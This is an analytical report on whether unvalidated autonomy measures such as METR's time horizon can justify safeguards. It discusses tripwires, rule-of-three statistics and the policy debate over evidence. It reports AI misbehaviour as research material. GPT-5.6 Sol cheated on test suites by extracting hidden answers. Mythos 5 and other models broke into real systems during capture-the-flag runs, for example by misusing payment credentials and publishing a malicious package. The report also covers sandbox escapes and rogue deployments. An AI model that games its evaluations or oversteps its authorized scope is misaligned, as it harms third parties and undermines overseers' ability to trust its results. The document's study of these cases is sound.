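# Acting on Unvalidated Measures of AI Autonomy Before Harm Occurs

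## What autonomy measures are and what would validate them

An autonomy measure is a test score or other indicator of how well an AI system can carry out long tasks and get past unexpected obstacles without human help. AI developers, outside evaluators and governments use these measures to judge whether a system could cause serious harm on its own and therefore needs stronger safeguards. Nobody has shown that the measures predict such harm, so the people who use them have to decide how much to rely on them.

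This problem arose in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, ran the model on a suite of software tasks before its release. The results give a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR (2026) reported that in one task it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts were counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

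The Decoder reported that METR did not believe the model was far above the state of the art. But anyone choosing safeguards before the release had two scores that differed by a factor of 24, and no study linked either score to a probability of harm. Such a study would have been needed even if there had been a single undisputed score.

### Three families of measure

Self-replication and resource-acquisition tasks test whether an AI system could sustain itself, for example by obtaining money and computing power and keeping copies of itself running. An early example protocol from METR targets systems that can carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without humans being the bottleneck. One of its threat models is an AI that acquires, pays for and maintains its own graphics processors at scale. The protocol's tasks range from a few minutes' research to finding a vulnerability in a network,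 writing a worm to exploit it and turning the network into a botnet, which would take a person 64 to 256 hours. Building a phishing site with a plausible domain and login page falls in between, at one to four hours.

The protocol converts the results into a single score in hours. Level n contains tasks that take a person between 4ⁿ and 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes, so level 0 tasks take one to four minutes. The evaluator averages the success rate within each level, adds the averages to get L, and converts L into hours with H = 4^L / 60. An agent that succeeds on every level 0 task and on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in levels 1 to 4 has L = 3.34 and scores about 1.7 hours.

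A single number leaves out a lot about what an agent can do. In one of METR's made-up examples, an agent completes 70% of day-long tasks and nothing longer, and scores 8.2 hours. In another, an erratic agent fails 30% of tasks that take several minutes but completes 20% of month-long ones, and scores 2.8 hours. For someone worried about botnets, the erratic agent is more dangerous despite its lower score.

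The time horizon also expresses ability in hours of human work, and it has become the best-known autonomy measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. The model then makes six attempts at each one. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its usual form is

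p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p equals one half, that is, where b·log t = a. It describes the difficulty of tasks and has nothing to do with how long an AI can run unattended; models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does a horizon of two hours mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

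Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research also bear on autonomy, because a system that can do such research with little human help could build its own successors. METR said in its protocol that this might be even more concerning than agents that acquire their own hardware. The most controlled evidence comes from small experiments. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, and gave them eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up on that task.

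METR has also tried to estimate the effect on a whole company. It found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as they had before, and that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace persisted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

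The size of a reported "speed-up" depends heavily on which quantity is measured. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster the inputs to progress must be growing to explain the doubling. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally and the computing power stays on its old path, the boost to labour has to be roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings Cotra's rough estimate of today's boost to about tenfold. Anthropic's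 staff informally report about twelvefold. A doubling and a twelvefold uplift can therefore describe the same company in the same month, so a threshold for "acceleration" means little unless it specifies the quantity.

### The latest time horizons

METR's suite had 228 tasks at the time of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, but only five were 16 hours or longer, so METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model with a measured horizon of at least 16 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. So by mid-2026, the test barely distinguished the best models from one another.

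*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with a suite that includes far longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks make it possible again to measure more capable models, but measurements in that range are uncertain because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The previous version had the same weakness, as METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

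These problems seem to affect the trend less than the individual horizon figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) tentatively estimated that noise in task lengths inflates the 50% horizons of leading models and that correcting for it might reduce them by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

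The time horizon is also an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. All this is a problem for a tripwire, a result fixed in advance that calls for a stated response when observed, because a tripwire on the time horizon is set at a particular level, and the level is the least secure part of the measurement.

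### Obstacles nobody planned for

How dangerous an autonomous AI system is depends heavily on what it does when its plan fails. Suppose an AI tries to rent its own servers. The provider may demand identification, a payment may bounce, or a security team may notice odd traffic and close the account. Nobody can list all such obstacles in advance, partly because some come from people reacting to what the system does. A system that gets stuck at the first unexpected obstacle is much less dangerous than its performance on the planned steps suggests.

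Fixed puzzles capture this ability poorly. A puzzle's designer has to make sure that it has a solution a scorer can recognise, so the designer has already met every obstacle in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. This is evidence that the model can adapt to unfamiliar rules. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including a later version of Astra, on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

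METR's longer tasks come closer. A typical one might involve debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. But the tasks are still self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. METR describes them as much "cleaner" than real work, and it found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Its November update added some open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on that task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below".

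METR had good reason to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure, since the model had not done the work. But a model that extracts the answer from hidden source code has got past an obstacle by a route the task's designers never intended. That behavior may be closer to dangerous autonomy than the task itself was, and the lower score leaves it out.

### Kinds of validity

Validity is how well a tool "actually measures what it claims to measure", according to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety. Validating a tool means finding out how well it does this. The theory of psychological testing distinguishes several kinds of validity, and an autonomy measure can do well on one and badly on another.

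A measure has content validity if its tasks cover the ability it is meant to measure. METR's suite consists mainly of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These cover much of what an AI would need to run its own servers, but very little of what it would need to persuade or hire people.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. The time horizon has some, since METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different absolute levels. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at 80% success, are 33 times those OpenAI records on its internal work and 41 times those Google records on its own. Even agreement would not prove the measure valid, since two tests that both use automatically scored software tasks may agree because they miss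 the same things.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure's scores forecast the outcome it should warn of. It is the kind of validity that matters most for a warning system. Nobody has established it for serious harm from autonomous AI, although researchers can test it against milder outcomes. METR conceded in its protocol that nobody had empirically verified its metric, and that hours of human work are not a great measure of "risk-relevant capabilities". It hoped to check the metric, but only against evaluators' best guesses about which models are dangerous.

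An unvalidated measure, then, is one whose predictive validity for the harm in question nobody has shown. It may still be accurate, and it may still be informative. A high score should raise an observer's odds of danger by the ratio

P(high score | dangerous) / P(high score | not dangerous).

There are no data from which to estimate this ratio for autonomy measures. The content of the tasks gives reason to think it is above one, because an AI that cannot finish an hour's programming is unlikely to manage a botnet for a month. Low scores are more informative than high ones, since skill at long tasks is probably necessary for this sort of harm but certainly not sufficient. This reasoning holds only if the testers got the model to do its best. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got a model to do and what it could do with better tools, prompting or training. A large gap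 removes most of the reassurance from a low score.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

To cause harm, a model needs capability, propensity (what it tends to do) and opportunity (the access it has and the safeguards around it). Autonomy tests mostly measure capability. For instance, in its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) looked at long, difficult tasks and stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment properties, or roughly whether its behaviour and goals are as intended.

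Propensity has to be tested separately from capability. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. Capability and propensity can therefore move in opposite directions, at least on a developer's test of its own models. A well-behaved model is still only partial protection, because someone could steal it and prompt or retrain it to do harm. METR's protocol includes this case, in which the thief supplies the propensity and much of the opportunity.

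Since harm needs all three,

P(harm) ≤ P(capable) × P(inclined | capable) × P(opportunity | capable and inclined).

A capability measure should be judged by how well it detects capability. If a model is certainly capable and the other two probabilities are 10% each, the chance of harm is at most 1%. Even if a test identified such models perfectly, harm would follow at most 1% of its warnings, and the test might look worthless if judged only by outcomes.

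### The four results of a tripwire

That standard is the danger level, the capability at which serious harm becomes plausible without further safeguards. There are four possible results, depending on whether a model has reached that level and whether a tripwire has fired.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Tripwire fires | Hit | False alarm |
| Tripwire does not fire | Miss | Correct silence |

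"Danger present" means that the model has reached the danger level, whether or not anyone comes to harm. Observers can see whether the tripwire fired (the row) but usually not whether danger is present (the column). If a tripwire fires, the developer adds safeguards and nothing bad happens, the result may be a hit where the safeguards worked or a false alarm where they weren't needed. If the tripwire doesn't fire, observers can't tell a miss from a correct silence until the harm begins.

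GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was in doubt because it depended on how METR scored the transcripts. If OpenAI had committed to adding safeguards at a horizon of, say, 24 hours, METR's lenient scoring would have triggered that commitment, but its stricter scoring of the same transcripts would not have.

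## The argument that outcome data arrive too late

The obvious way to find out which autonomy scores are dangerous is to record many models' scores, release the models and see which ones cause serious harm. But that plan needs the harm to happen. The objection to it has four steps:

1. Showing that a measure predicts a harm requires cases of that harm.
2. The harm in question is catastrophic and perhaps irreversible.
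3. Full validation can therefore come only after the event that the measure should have prevented.
4. A rule that demands validation before action is therefore a rule of never acting in time.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) makes a general version of this argument about "ruin", meaning harm from which a system cannot recover. Learning from experience fails in such cases because the evidence arrives too late to avoid the harm. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) applies the same reasoning to calls for better data early in the COVID-19 pandemic, stating that evidence "follows and never precedes rare impactful events".

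Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, that developers cannot wait to observe severe harms in the wild before deciding how to mitigate them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares waiting for certainty with buying home insurance once smoke is creeping under the kitchen door. But insurers know roughly how often houses burn down from the record of past fires. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so the argument shows why someone might want to act early without showing how large the risk is.

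### How much validation needs a catastrophe

If anything, step 1 is too mild as a claim about full validation, which would take more than one catastrophe. Suppose only one catastrophe were on record and a tripwire had fired before it. A tripwire that catches just 5% of dangers would fire before a single catastrophe 5% of the time, so the record would show, at 95% confidence, only that the tripwire catches more than 5% of dangers. To show at the same confidence that it catches at least 90%, it would have to fire before 29 catastrophes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

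Partial validation is easier, and engineers have a version of it. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, discuss safety-critical software, which has to be so reliable that nobody expects to see it fail in operation. Counting failures therefore cannot show whether the standards for checking such software are any good. They propose to start from how confident assessors are that the software contains no faults at all, given the standards its makers followed. If that confidence is c, and a faulty version would fail with probability f at each use, then

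P(no failure in n uses) = c + (1 − c)(1 − f)ⁿ.

The result never falls below c, no matter how many times the software runs. Evidence about how people built the software therefore supports a prediction about failures that nobody has seen.

AI developers have less information, since training shapes a model's abilities without anyone designing them one by one. But they can still check the parts of an argument that infers danger from test scores. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions such an argument needs. Evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways an AI could cause harm. A model that fails their test tasks must also fail at the dangerous tasks those tests stand in for. And evaluators must have drawn out the model's best performance. Experts can examine each assumption without waiting for a disaster.

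These checks are weakest for autonomy. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify the assumptions for misuse by people, because experts can learn to anticipate what a human attacker would try. They see no clear way to do so for an AI acting by itself, which might find a route that no human would take and that doesn't need the tested skills. Checks on the parts can probably show that a measure is bad more easily than they can show it is good. If a model fails the test tasks and then does the dangerous task in a sealed environment, the measure is wrong, but even a hundred models that fail at both would be only mildly reassuring.

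Researchers can also compare scores with milder outcomes, such as small frauds or contained security breaches. Whether the results carry over to catastrophes depends on how smoothly AI progresses. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that gradual increases in computing power and research effort won't produce large, sudden jumps in general capability. If they are right, lesser harms should usually come before greater ones, and researchers could test a measure against the lesser harms first. Barnett and Thiergart, however, know of no method for predicting whether there will be a gap between early signs and dangerous capabilities, or how large it will be. They also point out that evaluators have no track record of accurate forecasts, and may not see enough generations of models to build one before dangerous models arrive.

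### Recoverable and irreversible harms

Harms from autonomous AI could come in many sizes, but step 2 treats "the harm" as a single catastrophic event. An AI that rents servers with stolen money until the provider closes its account has done limited damage and left useful evidence. A botnet that disables hospitals for a week would be far worse, but society would recover and could learn from it. "Loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, might be permanent. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas.

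Taleb and colleagues limit their argument to harm that is both irreversible and widespread. For local harm, where past data make the risk easy to calculate, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They treat cigarettes as an intermediate case because there were grounds for precaution long before the evidence was conclusive. Researchers could eventually establish that smoking was harmful because millions of people smoked and fell ill separately. A single AI catastrophe that affected everyone at once would provide no comparable data.

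The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether society can recover from the harm. Waiting for outcome data means suffering a first disaster, and the data are useful only if society recovers and can prepare better for a second. Even then, waiting may be a terrible choice. Step 3 follows whether or not society can recover, as long as the step keeps the word "full".

### What an uneventful record shows

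Someone might reply that outcome data already exist. Developers have released many models, no AI has caused a catastrophe, and each release without one is a little evidence of safety. Statistical methods can estimate how strong that evidence is.

Suppose an event happens with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all pass without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this chance to 5%:

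(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the "rule of three", ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without harm, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 100 takes about 300. Thirty releases without harm would still be consistent with a rate of nearly 10% per release.

Drug researchers use the rule routinely. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who received the painkiller. If none of them had a liver problem, the investigators could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected some liver problems even without the drug, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not taken it. AI has no such comparison group, since nobody can observe what would have happened without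 the new model.

An uneventful record can be misleading even for a machine that engineers understand well. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches, and says that those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. At the 95% confidence level, nine successes in nine launches are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 28% on each flight.

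*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that treating the upper bound as an estimate of the rate can make side effects that nobody has observed look more common than they are. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in the next trial. After n quiet trials it is 1/(n + 2), if every rate was equally plausible beforehand, which is about 3% after 30 trials. Anyone with good reason to think catastrophes are rare should have a lower estimate both before and after the trials. The rule of three limits only how much reassurance the quiet record adds to what is already known.

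Counting conversations instead of releases does not solve the problem. People have had billions of conversations with AI systems, so the bound per conversation is tiny, but there will be billions more. After n trials without a catastrophe, the bound on the expected number of catastrophes in the next n trials is about three, whatever n is. For example, five years without a catastrophe rule out only average rates above three every five years, or one every 20 months.

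All of this assumes independent trials with a constant risk, but successive AI models are neither independent nor equally risky. Developers build each model to do things the last one could not, so a long series of safe releases does not show that the next model will be safe.

Suppose each new model is twice as likely as the previous one to cause a catastrophe, and ten models in a row cause none. The upper bound on the tenth model's risk is then 86%, compared with 26% if all ten had carried the same risk. Adding ninety more models without a catastrophe at the start of the series would hardly change the 86% bound, because those early models would have carried almost no risk. The record gives no upper bound for the eleventh model. Real risks may not double with each model, but anyone who cites the absence of catastrophes as evidence about the next model has to say how fast the risk could be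 growing.

Models also share training methods and safeguards. If thirty models depend on the same monitoring system, and that system has a flaw only a very capable model could exploit, thirty releases without incident are much weaker evidence that the system works than thirty independent tests would be.

Harm may also have gone unnoticed. When a study records no cases of harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed and for how long, before drawing conclusions. In AI, the companies hold much of the evidence. Casper and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023 and that the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. A catastrophe would be hard to hide, but the public could easily miss smaller failures that might warn of one.

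### The problem of prevented outcomes

Outcome data become even harder to interpret once people act on a warning, a problem medicine also faces. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) describes a hypothetical alert that fires at birth if a baby's risk of sepsis in the following week exceeds 5%. The treatment that follows prevents half of the cases that would otherwise occur. If the alert fires for 1,000 babies, of whom 100 would develop sepsis without treatment, then treatment prevents 50 cases. Someone who later checks the alerts against the outcomes finds that 5% were right, although the true figure was 10%. If treatment prevented every case, none of the alerts would appear right.

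An alert can also look accurate while helping nobody, if it mainly picks out patients who are "too far gone" for treatment to help and who then fall ill as predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes models that keep their apparent accuracy after doctors start using them, even though their use harms patients. A model that becomes worse at telling apart patients who will and won't fall ill may be doing good.

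Suppose an AI tripwire triggers a warning, and an observer thinks it equally likely to be a hit or a false alarm. If the danger is real, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe without safeguards, and safeguards remove nine-tenths of that chance. The developer adds the safeguards and no catastrophe occurs. This outcome had a probability of 99% if the danger was real and 100% if it wasn't, so the observer's probability of real danger falls only from 50% to 49.7%. With perfect safeguards, it would stay at 50%.

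A successful policy could make its tripwire look worthless when judged by outcomes, because models that trigger it get safeguards and cause no harm. If a catastrophe does occur, it will probably involve a model that did not trigger the tripwire. After some years, the record might show many warnings with no harm afterward and one catastrophe that the tripwire missed, which is also what a useless tripwire would produce.

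When doctors don't yet know whether a treatment helps, they can avoid this problem by randomly leaving some patients untreated. Few people would accept a control group of possibly dangerous models released without safeguards. Developers can get better evidence from the safeguards' logs. If the logs show that safeguards stopped a model from copying itself to outside servers, the warning was probably correct, even though no harm followed. If the logs are thorough and show no attempts, a false alarm becomes somewhat more likely. But the tripwire was measuring ability, and a model that never tried to copy itself may still have been able to.

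### Demanding some validation

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. It concludes that demanding validation means never acting in time, because full validation can't be finished in time. But a government could demand less than full validation. It might require testers to show that they drew out the model's full capabilities, that two differently designed tests agree, and that past scores have some relation to milder harms. Evaluators can meet all of these requirements before a catastrophe.

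Step 4 also assumes that nobody takes precautions until someone has validated the measure. Barnett and Thiergart would put the burden on developers, who would have to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Development would halt if the justifications were inadequate. Under such a rule, demanding validation leads to earlier action, because an unvalidated low score no longer counts as evidence of safety.

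But even a modest demand for evidence can take too long to meet. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, gives the example of a government that waits until a model crosses a tripwire and then needs another 24 months to pass a law. That may be too late, so the government has to have its response ready before the evidence arrives.

The argument also does not show that any particular measure is worth acting on. The designer of a worthless test could say, just as truthfully, that waiting for outcome data would mean waiting for a catastrophe. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* warns of "frivolous risk claims" for this reason. The four steps do establish that a lack of outcome data is not a decisive objection to a measure of catastrophic risk. The case for using the measure has to rest on what the test contains and how well it does on checks that people can carry out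 in advance.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma" for governments. Bengio wrote on behalf of 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries and several international organisations. Measures taken on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities leapt suddenly. Bengio suggested that early-warning systems might reduce the dilemma by triggering safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, or by requiring developers to show that a model is safe before release.

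The following year's edition put more emphasis on the drawbacks of acting early. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that premature policies could be harmful as well as ineffective, and that governments might entrench them. They also described an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. This gap makes both acting early and waiting riskier. A high score may overstate what a model can do in practice, and Bengio and colleagues stress that a failure to find risks does not mean that the risks are low. Neither edition recommends a policy, but several developers have acted on unvalidated measures without waiting for an attack. The 2026 edition reports that they added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

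The political dispute is about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues that the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments pursue "highly committal policy". It warns that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, go further. They think that estimating the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI is not meaningful, because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." They thus accept something close to step 1 but draw the opposite conclusion, that the absence of outcome data is a reason not to act on speculative estimates.

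Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is scarce partly because nobody has required companies to produce it. Researchers study what is easy to measure, companies disclose what suits them, and much academic work depends on industry money. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation for decades. They also complain that *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. It later added a general note about unlisted affiliations.

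These are reasons to look hard at who is asking for more evidence, but they don't show that the request is wrong. The tobacco analogy also has limits. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* points out that some leaders of AI companies draw attention to the dangers of their own technology, which tobacco executives did not do, though it adds that these AI leaders may hope to gain influence over regulators that way.

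The more useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a release. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register large models, commission outside risk assessments or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these are fairly cheap and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures.

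The two camps have moved close together on process rules. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded to the evidence dilemma with ways to generate more evidence. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* describes a related proposal, that policymakers should help experts reach a consensus that includes the points they are unsure about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that policymakers set up ways for leading developers to report evidence. Several governments have begun to do so, though Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to know how useful the new reports will be.

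A tripwire combines the two kinds of regulation. It makes a developer run an autonomy test and publish the score, which is a process rule, and withhold the model if the score passes a threshold, which is a substantive rule. Doubts about the test's validity support the process rule, because they are a reason to collect more scores. Bommasani and the 2024 co-authors wanted a plan that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability, to policy responses. Transformer noted that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that AI companies had already begun to make. Both camps can therefore accept a tripwire in principle, but they still have to settle how much evidence its most expensive responses require.

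## What can be tested before a catastrophe

By the end of 2026, researchers could check autonomy measures in several ways without waiting for a disaster. They could compare the scores with a mild harm, because AI agents had broken into real organizations' systems during safety tests. Researchers had also tried AI models on ordinary professional work and proposed a way to check whether results on safe tasks predict results on dangerous ones.

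### Break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into another organization's systems. It found a fourth in August. In September, Anthropic reported that a later search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

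In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to buy a phone number with other people's payment credentials and with cryptocurrency. It then found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

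The failed payments and blocked email services were real obstacles, unlike those in a fixed puzzle, and some existed to stop this kind of abuse. So the episode is probably better evidence of dangerous autonomy than a score on a self-contained programming task.

The autonomy scores from the same period are consistent with it. METR's tests in June could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities. The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the released version a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, then the longest on record. METR could not have fitted these scores to the incidents, because Anthropic did not discover the incidents until later.

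Two high scores and two break-ins are weak evidence that the scores predict break-ins, and Opus 4.6 got its score only after its break-in. A fair test would compare how far models with different scores got when they tried to break in, including weaker models that got stuck. A search for serious break-ins can't provide that comparison because it finds only the successful attempts. Anthropic cautioned that the incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*.

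### Capability, propensity or a bad test environment

Some security specialists blamed the test environments. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar called that incident more of a containment story than an attacker story, and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure of its own incidents. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

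The environment made a large difference to how often harm occurred. Anthropic's first three incidents spanned six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, though many of the other runs may never have had a working connection. In a similar exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (about 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody had misconfigured anything in that test, so a misconfigured environment cannot be the whole explanation.

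To find the rest of the explanation, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and edited the evidence it was given. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it attributed them to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

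All three explanations are therefore partly right. The open connection provided the opportunity, the models' tendencies led them to use it, and their capabilities determined how far they got. An autonomy score measures only capability. Anthropic considers the internal research model in another of the incidents roughly as capable as Mythos 5, but that model stopped its attack once it realized that its target was real. No capability score could have predicted this difference. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued the attack in Anthropic's reruns.

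### What the risk assessments had said

Risk assessments combine capability scores with evidence about behavior, so they had a better chance of giving warning. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The break-ins neither confirm nor refute this judgment, because they were not catastrophes and involved later models, and because "very low" is not a number that anyone can score.

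METR came closer to an advance warning. Before anyone disclosed Anthropic's incidents, it said publicly that AI agents could plausibly escape control in a small way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to an online summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission. The agents in Anthropic's incidents instead went too far in pursuit of an assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond it.

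Anthropic's propensity tests did worse. Its audits before release did not reveal misalignment of this severity, and it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. One result did give some warning. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practiced on exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its way. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so it did not affect Anthropic's decision. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now regards the choice as a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior.

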